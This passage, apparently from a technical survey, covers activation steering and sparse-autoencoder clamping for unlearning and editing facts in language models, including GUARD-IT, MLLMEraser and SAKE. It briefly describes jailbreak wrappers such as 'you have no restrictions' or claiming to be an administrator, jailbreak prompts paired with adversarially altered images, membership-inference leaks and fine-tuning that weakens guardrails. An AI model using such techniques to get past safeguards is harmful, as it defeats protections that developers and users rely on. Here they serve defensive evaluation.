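| $(3,4)$, a prompt that recalls the fact | $(3,2)$ | $(3,0)$ |
| $(3,0)$, a typical contrasting prompt | $(3,-2)$ | $(3,0)$ |

Subtracting the vector shifts every state by the same amount, even states with no component along it. Projecting the vector out leaves those states unchanged and needs no coefficient, so projection seems safer.

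But zero isn't always a normal value. Suppose the means were $(3,5)$ and $(3,1)$. The difference would still be $(0,4)$, and projection would still give $(3,0)$, although an ordinary prompt has a second component of 1. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that projection can leave the state somewhere meaningless, and reports that one model produced nonsense as a result. The remedy is to set the component to a chosen value $q$, as Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, do:

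$$h' = h + (q - h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one. Taking $q = 1$ from the retain mean gives $(3,1)$. If $q$ comes from another prompt, this is activation patching along a single direction.

Subtracting one mean from the other can also go wrong. If the retain mean were $(6,0)$ and the forget mean $(3,4)$, the difference would be $(-3,4)$, and subtracting this difference from an activation would increase the component that the two sets share. GUARD-IT avoids this by removing the part of the forget mean that points along the retain mean, which leaves $(0,4)$.

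### Adding a direction for not knowing

A developer can also push the model towards the state it enters when it lacks an answer. The vector is then the mean for questions about unfamiliar things minus the mean for questions about familiar ones, and the developer adds it:

$$h' = h + c\,u, \qquad u = \bar h_{\text{unknown}} - \bar h_{\text{known}}$$

This avoids having to find a direction for the fact, because one vector can serve for any fact.

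In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions of this kind with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a hidden state into many components, few of them active at once. They looked for components that were active mostly on films, cities, songs and basketball players that Google's Gemma 2 models could recall nothing about. Adding the best component to the 2-billion-parameter chat model's hidden state, at about twice the hidden state's normal length, made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities. Adding it could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.

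Ferrando and colleagues found that the vector triggered a stock refusal and also weakened the attention that normally copies a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt. This is some evidence that the vector blocks recall, since the attribute may never reach the position from which the model answers. The attribute could still be present at the subject's own position.

Che and Li tested whether the model itself uses this direction when it declines to answer. On 400 questions about unfamiliar entities, strong steering increased how often the model declined, from 33% to 79%. They then set the component along this direction, at the entity's last token only, to a high value that it reaches on ordinary prompts. The rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Forcing the component up to the value that steering produces raised the rate by 12 points. So the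 strong vector seems to work by pushing the model into states it doesn't normally enter. It may still suppress an answer, but that doesn't mean the model is in the same condition as one that never learned the fact.

A direction computed from averages did better in one model. Che and Li took questions about familiar entities and replaced each one's component along this direction with the component from a matched question about an unfamiliar entity. The swap reproduced 89% of the normal 45-percentage-point gap in how often Llama 3.1 8B declines the two kinds of question, but only 27% of the 28-point gap in Gemma 2 2B.

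Directions for not knowing also overlap with directions for refusing harmful requests. Itai and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.19 between the two in Qwen3-4B (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). The overlap is small, but steering along either direction changed both behaviours. When asked about a film role, the unsteered model said it didn't recognise the character, but it invented an actress after they subtracted the harmful-request direction.

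### Do single facts have directions?

All of these methods assume that models represent a property as a direction in the space of hidden states, so that moving along that direction changes the property and little else. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a model uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B use to represent the days of the week.

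The weak version is well supported for broad traits. Studies in the survey found directions for sentiment, refusal and truthfulness in several models. One direction may still be too few for a broad trait, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues about refusal. The evidence for factual relations is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations whose two sides often appear together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but none for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Private facts about individuals, which people often want suppressed, are probably rarer still.

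A fact also differs in structure from a trait because it links a subject to an object through a relation. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on triples such as (Miles Davis, plays, trumpet), in which a single linear transformation approximated the step from subject to object reasonably well. This can be written as $o \approx W s$, where $s$ is the subject's hidden state, $o$ represents the object and the matrix $W$ represents the relation. The same $W$ applies to many subjects, and no part of it is specific to the Space Needle.

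This has an awkward consequence for steering. Subtracting $v$ from the subject's state changes the result by

$$W(s - v) - Ws = -Wv$$

and $s$ has dropped out. A vector strong enough to cancel Seattle for the Space Needle would push equally hard against Seattle for Pike Place Market. Real models are only approximately linear, so the effects would differ somewhat, but the vector alone cannot restrict the change to one landmark. With refusal or sentiment this is no problem, because the developer usually wants the same shift on a wide range of prompts.

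The subject's state also holds much of the model's other information about the subject, according to research summarised in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026). A vector applied to that state may therefore disturb the model's recall of the Space Needle's height or opening date as well as its location.

Experiments on adding knowledge support the same conclusion. Bas and Novak compared steering with instructing the model, and had GPT-4.1 score the results out of 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and instructions 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, which requires knowledge of the person, steering scored 51.4 and instructions 89.1. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that traits affecting the overall structure and style of a text were the easiest to steer.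 Neither study tried to suppress a fact, which may well be easier than supplying one, since many kinds of damage to a model will stop it from answering correctly.

### A negative result on Zephyr-7B

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present the most direct evidence against unlearning by steering in *Beyond forgetting*. They tested Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, and on MMLU, which measures general knowledge across 57 subjects. Successful unlearning would lower the WMDP score without changing the MMLU score.

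One set of experiments used a truthfulness vector, taken from the weights of a simple classifier trained to separate true from false answers by their hidden states. The vector was added while the models ran, or projected out, at a range of strengths. This clearly affected truthfulness as measured by the TruthfulQA benchmark. But the WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together, so no strength produced selective forgetting.

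Training towards the same vector worked much better. Dang and colleagues adjusted weights in three early layers so that, on hazardous text, the hidden state at layer 7 moved to

$$h_{\text{target}} = h_{\text{original}} + c\,w$$

where $w$ is the truthfulness vector. A second term in the training objective kept the states on other text where they were. In a variant, the target was the original state with its component along $w$ reduced or reversed. The scores for Zephyr-7B were:

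| Zephyr-7B | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Trained to add the truthfulness vector | 28.2 | 54.9 |
| Trained to add a random vector | 25.6 | 55.9 |
| Trained to ablate the truthfulness vector | 32.9 | 52.0 |
| Trained to ablate a random vector | 50.2 | 57.7 |

Guessing would score about 25% on WMDP, so training towards either vector removed most of the model's advantage over chance. The random vector worked slightly better than the truthfulness vector, so the vector's meaning mattered little when the model learned to add it. The method worked because it shifted activations on hazardous text by a large amount and included a loss term that protected everything else.

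That limits how far the negative result for steering generalizes. The steering vectors encoded traits such as truthfulness, so there was little reason to expect them to remove knowledge of biology. Dang and colleagues did not steer with a vector made from the hazardous material itself. The comparison was also uneven, because training used separate examples of what to forget and what to keep, while the steering they describe did not check whether a question was hazardous. In GUARD-IT, the smallest Llama model lost all measured usefulness when the vector was applied to every input, which shows how much such a check can matter.

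The experiment rules out a fairly crude form of steering for broad fields of knowledge in two 7-billion-parameter models. It leaves open whether a vector would work if it were built from the material to be forgotten and applied only to relevant questions. Dang and colleagues also concede that their training may only mask the knowledge, so the better scores in the table don't show that the association was removed.

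### MLLMEraser

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMEraser*, had more success by steering multimodal models, which take images as well as text, towards refusal. The ideal contrasting examples would come from a model that had already forgotten the information, but the purpose of steering is to avoid having to make one. So they used the model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests as a stand-in for forgetting.

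In one set of examples, the model refuses harmful requests paired with ordinary images. In the other, it answers jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get past its safeguards. Ding and colleagues paired these prompts with images whose pixels they altered slightly to make a harmful answer more likely. The "erasure direction" $d$ is the mean hidden state for the refused requests minus the mean for the answered ones. It contains nothing specific to the people or facts that the model is supposed to forget.

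The forget set comes in only when the method decides where to apply the direction. Ding and colleagues replace the fixed vector with one that depends on the current state:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,W P h$$

The matrix $P$ removes the directions that the retain-set states occupy, so $Ph$ is close to zero for retain-set prompts and steering barely affects them. A second matrix, $W$, is fitted so that $WPh$ is close to $d$ for prompts in the forget set. Both matrices are calculated directly from saved hidden states.

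They tested the method on MLLMU-Bench, which contains pictures of invented people and questions about them, and used 5% of the profiles as the forget set. The table gives the percentage of the benchmark's classification questions answered correctly.

| Questions about | LLaVA-1.5-7B before | After | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People to be forgotten | 42.4 | 11.2 | 67.2 | 19.2 |
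| The same people, with reworded text and altered images | 40.0 | 25.2 | 68.8 | 38.4 |
| People to be retained | 45.2 | 43.5 | 66.2 | 65.9 |
| Real celebrities | 47.0 | 45.4 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

The five training-based methods in the comparison forgot less on these questions, and most of them damaged the retained profiles more. Both parts of MLLMEraser contributed to its results. Qwen still answered 48.4% of the forget-set questions correctly when the direction was made from text alone. Its accuracy on real celebrities fell to 4.1% when the full direction was applied to every input.

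The suppression was noticeably weaker when the wording and images changed, perhaps because the altered questions produce hidden states that $W$ matches less well to the erasure direction. Ding and colleagues measured only the answers and did not compare them with those of a retain-only model. Since the direction came from refusals, the low scores probably mean that the model withheld answers. *ASRU* (2026) starts from a similar refusal direction for multimodal models, but trains the model towards it instead of adding it at run time.

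## How is steering confined to the questions that ask for the fact?

A vector strong enough to suppress a fact tends to damage other answers too. A working system therefore needs a gate that checks each input and turns steering on only when the input concerns the forget set. GUARD-IT has such a gate. Turani and colleagues compared GUARD-IT with 16 other methods on TOFU, and also combined its gate with an instruction to refuse instead of steering.

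### Preparing the vectors

Preparation happens once for each forget set and takes minutes. A sentence encoder, a small separate network, converts every text in the forget set into a vector, so that texts on similar topics get similar vectors. The k-means algorithm then groups these vectors into clusters. The number of clusters is chosen using a score that compares each text's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster.

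The language model then processes the same texts. For each text $d$, GUARD-IT takes the hidden states at a layer about a quarter of the way through the network and averages them over all tokens, which gives $h_d$. The stored vector for cluster $C_k$ is the mean over its texts:

$$\bar h_k^f = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{d \in C_k} h_d$$

GUARD-IT also stores one mean, $\bar h^r$, for the whole retain set. It clusters the forget set because a single average over varied examples could cancel out conflicting directions.

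### From a question to a rotation

When a question $x$ arrives, the encoder converts it into a vector $\phi(x)$, and the gate measures its cosine similarity to the centre $c_k$ of each cluster. Every cluster that reaches a threshold of 0.55 counts as active:

$$K(x) = \{k : \cos(c_k, \phi(x)) \ge 0.55\}$$

If no cluster is active, the model runs normally. Otherwise, GUARD-IT averages the stored vectors of the active clusters into one vector $p$ and removes the part that points along the retain mean:

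$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot \bar h^r}{\|\bar h^r\|^2}\,\bar h^r$$

It then scales $v$ to $\bar\rho$, the typical length of hidden states on the forget and retain texts, so that a given strength $\alpha$ has a similar effect in models of different sizes. Finally, it subtracts the scaled vector and restores the state's original length:

$$\hat v = \bar\rho\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}, \qquad h' = (h - \alpha \hat v)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h - \alpha \hat v\|}$$

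In the earlier two-dimensional example, the forget mean is $(3,4)$ and the retain mean is $(3,0)$. Removing the shared part leaves $(0,4)$. If hidden states typically have length 5, the calibrated vector is $(0,5)$. At a strength of 0.2, steering first moves a state at $(3,4)$ to $(3,3)$, which has length 4.24. Stretching it back to length 5 gives about $(3.5, 3.5)$, which is turned 8 degrees from the original state.

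The same operation turns $(5,0)$, a state with no component along the vector, by 11 degrees to about $(4.9, -1.0)$. This turn is larger than the one for the state that contained the forget component. The rotation itself therefore does not spare unrelated states, so GUARD-IT relies on the gate to protect them.

Turani and colleagues tested steering without the gate by merging all the clusters into one vector and applying it to every question. They measured utility, TOFU's combined score for questions about retained authors, real authors and general facts. In the Llama model with 1 billion parameters (1B), utility fell from 0.60 to 0.00 on both forget sets. In the 3B model, it fell from 0.67 to 0.52 and 0.54. This experiment removed the gate and the clusters together, but removing the gate is the more likely cause of the drop, because the damage was to questions that GUARD-IT would normally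 leave alone.

### Does the gate recognise facts or topics?

The threshold comes from a comparison with 5,000 samples of web text, most of which fall well below it. Questions about retained TOFU authors are closer to the forget set, with similarity that peaks at about 0.42, and a few cross the threshold. The gate fired on 1% of held-out questions.

Turani and colleagues also replaced the encoder with BM25, a search-engine formula that scores matching words, and the results were just as good. This suggests that the gate recognises topics and would be poor at distinguishing which fact a question asks for. A gate meant to hide the Space Needle's location would probably also fire on a question about its height. Such errors don't lower scores on TOFU, because each forget set contains everything the model has learned about the authors in it.

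A gate can also control interventions other than steering. *Decoding-Unlearning* (Pu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to detect questions about the forgotten material, then changes how the model chooses its next token. Because this intervention comes so late, it is more likely to stop the model from giving the answer than to stop it from recalling it.

### Results on TOFU

The main comparison used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the forget sets of 2 and 10 authors. Of the 16 baselines, 12 retrain the weights and four act while the model runs. Turani and colleagues combined four measures of memory for the correct answers into a forgetting score between 0 and 1. Their overall score was the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, and they used a classifier to detect gibberish.

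The aim is to match the forgetting scores of retain-only models, which were between 0.61 and 0.65, so a higher score is not always better. The last column of the table excludes methods that lost more than half their utility or produced mostly gibberish.

| Model and forget set | Forgetting, retain-only | Forgetting, GUARD-IT | Overall, GUARD-IT | Overall, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 2 authors | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.58 (PDU) |
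| 3B, 2 authors | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.62 (CEU) |
| 8B, 2 authors | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 (CEU) |
| 1B, 10 authors | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 (WGA) |
| 3B, 10 authors | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 (UNDIAL) |
| 8B, 10 authors | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.65 (SimNPO) |

All the baselines named in the table retrain the weights. GUARD-IT won three of the six comparisons. On the 8B model with 10 authors, UNDIAL, which trains a model on adjusted versions of its own outputs, beat GUARD-IT on forgetting (0.60 against 0.53), utility (0.68 against 0.64) and fluency (0.85 against 0.83). SimNPO had a slightly higher overall score than UNDIAL, but its fluency was only 0.58.

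GUARD-IT's advantage is its consistency. Its forgetting score was at least 0.53 in every Llama configuration, its utility stayed within 0.01 of the original model's, and its output never degenerated into gibberish. Every baseline failed at least one of these tests in at least one configuration. With 10 authors, for example, simple gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forgotten answers badly, reduced utility to 0.00 at all three model sizes.

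Tuning the layer and strength for each forget set raised the 8B model's overall score on the 2-author set from 0.58 to 0.64. Forgetting scores also varied between model families. Two Gemma 4 models scored between 0.53 and 0.60, close to the retain-only scores. Two small Qwen 3.5 models scored only 0.35 to 0.43, compared with 0.51 to 0.56 for retain-only models, even at five times the strength used on the smaller Llama models.

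### A refusal instruction behind the same gate

A gate could make the model refuse instead of steering it. To test this, Turani and colleagues kept the gate, clusters and threshold but replaced the rotation with an instruction to reply only with a brief refusal. On the 1B model with 2 authors, this version had a forgetting score of 0.13, compared with 0.68 for GUARD-IT. With 10 authors, the scores were 0.14 and 0.63. Utility was the same for both methods, as expected because they share a gate.

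The forgetting score can expose a withheld answer because it does not depend only on what the model chooses to write. Three of its four parts use a technique called teacher forcing. The evaluator gives the model the question and the correct answer up to some token, reads off the prediction for the next token, and repeats this for the whole answer. Lee and colleagues write the resulting answer probability as

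$$\text{Prob} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, so the score is 0.9. An instruction to refuse might reduce the first token's probability to 0.001, since the model now wants to begin with an apology. If the other nine probabilities stay the same, the score is still 0.46. Once the evaluator has supplied the opening words, the model continues with what it knows. A model that had never learned the fact would give low probabilities to the tokens that state it, wherever they came in the answer.

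The forgetting score has four parts, which are the probability of a reworded answer, the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, a version of the Truth Ratio, and extraction strength. Extraction strength measures how much of the answer the model can complete after seeing its beginning. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the rest, its extraction strength is 0.75.

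Scoring only the generated text is less reliable. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OpenUnlearning* with 30 models trained on a TOFU forget set and 30 trained without it. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This means a randomly chosen model that knew the answers outscored a randomly chosen one that didn't 79% of the time.

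The refusal control is flawed, though, because the 1B model must usually have ignored the instruction and answered. Its text still had a ROUGE score of 0.80 with 2 authors and 0.72 with 10, against 0.86 to 0.90 for the original model, whereas a brief refusal shares few words with the correct answer. A model that reliably refused would be a fairer test of whether the score can distinguish withholding from forgetting.

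A low likelihood doesn't prove that steering blocked recall, because steering at the last layer could also lower the likelihood. GUARD-IT steers much earlier, so it could plausibly block recall, but its forgetting score is based entirely on the model's outputs.

### Forget Quality

On the 2-author set, GUARD-IT's Forget Quality was 0.77 for the 1B model, 0.92 for the 3B model and 0.63 for the 8B model. All are well above 0.05, so the test did not distinguish the steered models from retain-only ones. The refusal control scored 0.003 on the 1B model.

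With 10 authors, the p-values fell to 0.0014, 0.0043 and 0.0093, so the steered models were clearly distinguishable from retain-only models. The larger set has 200 questions instead of 40, which makes a difference easier to detect.

The baselines had similar trouble. NPO, which trains a model to make the answers it should forget less likely, reached 0.14 on the 1B model with 10 authors, but the model's utility fell to 0.45. No method in the comparison passed the test on the larger set while keeping full utility.

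A model that generates gibberish can also pass Forget Quality, because the metric doesn't depend on the text a model generates. GRUN, which trains a gate and a small change to hidden states for each request, scored 0.58 on Forget Quality on the 3B model with 2 authors, but its fluency was 0.07 out of 1.

### Questions that still get an answer

On the 1B model with 10 authors, the gate fired on 86% of questions about the forgotten authors. The other 14% went through the unmodified model, which could still answer them. Turani and colleagues then wrapped each question in seven kinds of jailbreak, such as telling the model that it has no restrictions or that the user is an administrator. The gate fired on 74% of these. The average ROUGE score was 0.37, compared with 0.63 without the gate, so the jailbreaks weakened the defence, but it still worked fairly well.

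These jailbreaks repeated the original question word for word. In a separate test, rewording the questions did not visibly change the forgetting score. Neither test covers indirect questions that avoid naming the author, which an encoder that matches topics might represent quite differently.

Even when the gate fires, the rotation may be too weak. One test question was about how his parents' jobs influenced the writing of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. The 8B model still gave both jobs correctly. The 3B model gave the father's job as chef and the mother's as florist, while the 1B model's answer was only that the jobs had shaped his worldview. The 3B model's answer is a separate problem because a user couldn't tell that it is false.

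Another kind of leak occurs when someone can tell whether a text was in the training data. Membership inference tests check for this, typically using the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. Before steering, five such tests separated the forgotten texts from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 1.00. With GUARD-IT, the AUC fell to about 0.25 on four of the tests and to 0.71 on the fifth.

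GUARD-IT roughly halved the leak but also inverted it, so its AUC of 0.25 is not a success. The ideal is 0.5, and a lower value means that steering pushed the loss on forgotten texts above the loss on texts the model had never seen. An attacker who knew this could treat unusually high loss as a sign of membership and get an AUC of 0.75.

### Repeated requests and quantized models

Deletion requests usually arrive over time. Turani and colleagues split the 10-author set into ten equal parts and submitted them one after another to the 1B and 3B models. After each request, GUARD-IT rebuilt its clusters from everything submitted so far. Its overall score after the sixth, eighth and tenth requests was 0.62 on the 1B model and 0.61 on the 3B model. Eight of the 16 combinations of retraining method and model ended at 0.00, because each round of training added to the damage from earlier rounds.

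GUARD-IT has an obvious advantage here because it always restarts from the original weights. But the evaluation covered all ten parts every time, and the score was the same after six requests as after ten, so the system was already suppressing questions it had not yet been asked to suppress. Turani and colleagues attribute this to topics shared between the parts, which fits with a gate that recognises topics. They found no rise in false alarms on retained authors, so the extra suppression seems to have stayed within the forget set.

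Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, can undo unlearning by rounding away small changes to the weights. GUARD-IT avoids this problem by computing its vectors from the quantized model. Its overall scores at 4 and 8 bits differed by at most 0.01 in five of six settings. In the sixth, the 1B model with 2 authors, it scored 0.58 at 4 bits and 0.65 at 8 bits.

GUARD-IT led all the quantized comparisons on the 8B model, but UNDIAL had a higher overall score in six of the eight on the smaller models. On the 3B model with 2 authors, UNDIAL's forgetting score was 0.08 at full precision in the main comparison and 0.71 at 8 bits. Rounding tends to bring facts back, so it probably didn't cause the rise. The two experiments probably trained UNDIAL differently. If so, the 0.08 in the main comparison understates what the method can do.

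### Hazardous knowledge and real texts

GUARD-IT uses a gate and a vector built from the hazardous material, both of which were missing from Dang and colleagues' unsuccessful attempt to steer Zephyr-7B. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, GUARD-IT reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to chance, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. RMU, a training method that pushes hidden states on hazardous text towards a random direction, reduced the two scores to 28.2% and 57.5%.

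This shows that gated steering can lower scores on a whole field of knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the vector's direction matters, because with a good gate, almost any large disturbance would reduce accuracy on the gated questions to chance. A random vector with the same gate would be a useful comparison.

GUARD-IT shows a different weakness on MUSE, a benchmark built on real news articles and the Harry Potter books. On questions about the news articles, a model retrained without the forget set scored 33.1, presumably because it could work out some of the answers or had learned them elsewhere. The model steered with GUARD-IT scored 0.7, although its utility was almost identical to the retrained model's and it reproduced the articles' wording about as often (19.9 against 20.8). Failing questions that the retrained model could answer may suit someone who wants silence on a topic, but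 it is a poor match to the standard definition of unlearning.

### Clamping the features of a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders, which Ferrando and colleagues used to find directions for unfamiliar entities, offer a different kind of gate, one that acts on each token. An autoencoder approximately rebuilds a hidden state from its components, called features, each with an activation $f_j(h)$:

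$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j(h)\, d_j$$

Each feature $j$ has its own direction $d_j$. Setting its activation to a chosen value is called clamping. If a developer clamps an active feature to $-c$, the hidden state changes by

$$\Delta h = -(f_j(h) + c)\, d_j$$

This is steering along $d_j$, and it affects only tokens on which the feature is active.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on small Gemma models with the biology part of WMDP. One feature was active on text about evolution and natural selection, and also on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall at values between $-10$ and $-15$, and around $-20$ the model gave the wrong answer, C, a probability above 0.99.

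The intervention worked only when it pushed the state well past zero. Deleting the feature's contribution was not enough, perhaps because other features carried the same information. The intervention also replaced a confident right answer with a confident wrong one, whereas a model that lacked the knowledge would probably spread its guesses more evenly.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the features' directions mattered. They still intervened only where the original features were active, but injected the directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma 2 2B, this suppressed much less knowledge and damaged ordinary text more. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked about as well as the original ones. Clamping 10 to 20 features could suppress much of the hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, but its side effects were similar to or larger than those of the unlearning method RMU.

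Part of the problem is that steering is triggered too easily. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) found that feature activations are seldom exactly zero, so a rule that clamps every activation above zero intervenes too often. Their Clamp Prime method raises the threshold slightly. In their Refusal Clamp method, any hazardous feature above the threshold triggers a change to a separate feature associated with refusal.

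| Gemma 2 2B | WMDP biology (%) | Four MMLU subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

Both forms of clamping suppressed the targeted knowledge slightly more than RMU did, but they also reduced general knowledge more, so neither is a clear improvement. Refusal Clamp sets the refusal feature to a large *negative* value, which should make refusal less likely, so it probably works by disrupting the model on gated tokens.

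### Judging the whole question

A biology feature may be active on a word or two of a harmless question. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by examining the whole input before any clamping. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, first selects a set $S$ of features whose squared activations are much larger on the forget set than on the retain set. For an input of $T$ tokens, it then computes the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active:

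$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists j \in S : f_j(h_t) > 0\big]$$

If this share exceeds a threshold, the method clamps every selected feature on every token; otherwise, the model runs unchanged. The threshold is usually the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on the retain set, so about 5% of retain texts exceed it by design.

Muhamed and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on questions it originally answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, so the original model scores 100%. For each method, they reported the settings that suppressed the most while keeping at least 99% of the MMLU score.

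| Method | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Static clamping, as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2 | 99.0 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6 | 99.3 |

Static clamping could suppress as much at high strengths, but it also lowered MMLU scores. Most of the improvement therefore comes from not steering on harmless questions. Better feature selection also helped, lowering the WMDP score by a further 8% on average at the same strength.

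The method also worked without a forget set. Muhamed and colleagues chose 20 features by searching published feature descriptions for "Biology", set the threshold by trial and error, and did better than RMU. This is convenient for a broad subject, but a private individual is unlikely to have a feature with a published description.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the hazardous test questions, as a customer with access to a fine-tuning service might. When the guardrail was off during training and active only when the model answered questions, accuracy rose slowly over the ten rounds of training. So a gate calibrated on the original model may become less effective if the model's activations change.

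### Features for one person

Standard autoencoders are poorly suited to narrow targets because of how researchers train them. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, describe a hidden state as a sum of components, where component $j$ has average squared size $E_j$ and the autoencoder captures a fraction $C_j$ of it. Under simplifying assumptions, the training loss for reconstruction is

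$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j E_j (1 - C_j)$$

An autoencoder's loss falls far more when it captures a little more of a large component than when it captures the same fraction of a small one. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the three largest directions of background text had about 329 times as much energy as the three largest that remained in text about the forgotten authors after the background directions were removed. Giving one author a separate feature would therefore reduce the loss very little.

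SCALPEL trains an autoencoder with an added objective that rewards similar features for different rewordings of text about the same author, and different features for retained text. Each author's five best features were on average 24.5 times as active on that author as on background text, compared with 1.9 times for a standard autoencoder. On TOFU's 20-author forget set, subtracting these features gave a trade-off between forgetting and utility competitive with RMU and another retraining method, while a standard autoencoder did clearly worse.

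Zehavi and colleagues intervene at the fourth layer from the end, later than GUARD-IT does. If Kim and colleagues are right about when answers form, this may often be too late to block recall.

Larger autoencoders can help too, as Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) found in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They weakened the features most specific to each TOFU author and divided the increase in loss on that author by the increase on retained authors. In a 1B Llama model, this ratio rose from 3.1 with about 4,000 features to 6.1 with about 64,000. In GPT-2 Small, it fell from 2.3 to 2.0. No layer was reliably best across models.

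Even a ratio of 6 leaves some damage to retained authors. Some of this damage may come from the autoencoder, because Hatua and colleagues replaced each hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. Zehavi and colleagues found that this harmed performance before they had removed any features, so they subtracted features from the original state instead. Both groups targeted everything the model had stored about an author, and neither tested whether a feature could separate one fact about a person from the rest.

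## Can steering replace one fact with another?

The methods above try to make a model fail on certain questions. When a fact is out of date, the model also has to give the new answer. Weight editors such as ROME do this by changing parameters. Two steering methods, SAKE and MEGA, try to do it while the model runs. On one benchmark they match or beat the weight editors, but on another they often fail to produce the new answer.

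### SAKE maps old states to new ones

Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) argue that most knowledge-editing methods handle related questions badly because they represent a fact by a single prompt. Their method, SAKE (Steering Activations for Knowledge Editing), represents it by the model's hidden states for many sentences that depend on the fact. For example, a developer who wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris would use many sentences that depend on the Space Needle's location.

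GPT-4 or a human expert first writes about 100 unfinished sentences that "Paris" should now complete, such as "The Space Needle stands in the city of". The set can also include implications of the edit, such as "The country where the Space Needle stands is", which "France" should now complete.

The model then processes these sentences in two versions. The source version is either the sentence alone or the sentence after a request to repeat it with "Seattle" at the end. The target version starts with an instruction not to mention Seattle and to repeat the sentence with "Paris", followed by the unfinished sentence. For each version, SAKE saves the last token's hidden state after the final layer. The target states are therefore the final layer's outputs when the model has just read the new answer in its prompt.

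From the two sets of states, SAKE computes the means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ and the covariance matrices $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$, which describe how widely the states spread and how their components vary together. It then fits a map $m(h) = Ah + b$ with

$$A = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_t - A\mu_s$$

If both sets follow normal distributions, this map turns the source distribution into the target distribution while moving the states by the smallest possible average squared distance. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport map.

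SAKE also needs a gate, which measures the distance between a new prompt's embedding and the centre of the edit's source prompts. If the distance is below a threshold, SAKE replaces the final state $h$ with $m(h)$; otherwise, the model runs normally. A looser threshold applies the edit to more paraphrases but also changes more unrelated answers. Each edit has its own map and centre, so a developer can withdraw it by deleting both, but fitting and storing a large matrix for every fact takes compute and memory.

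### What the matrix adds to a vector

A steering vector shifts every state by the same amount. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Representation Surgery* that this is the smallest change that gives two groups of states the same mean. The shift leaves the covariance unchanged, so the shifted states may still be spread differently from the other group. SAKE uses the formula that results from requiring the covariances to match as well. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that this formula reduces to adding a vector when the two covariances are already equal.

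A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the source states have mean $(3,4)$ and standard deviations of 2 and 1 along the two axes, while the target states have mean $(3,0)$ and standard deviations of 1 and 1. If the components are uncorrelated, the formula gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{2} & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

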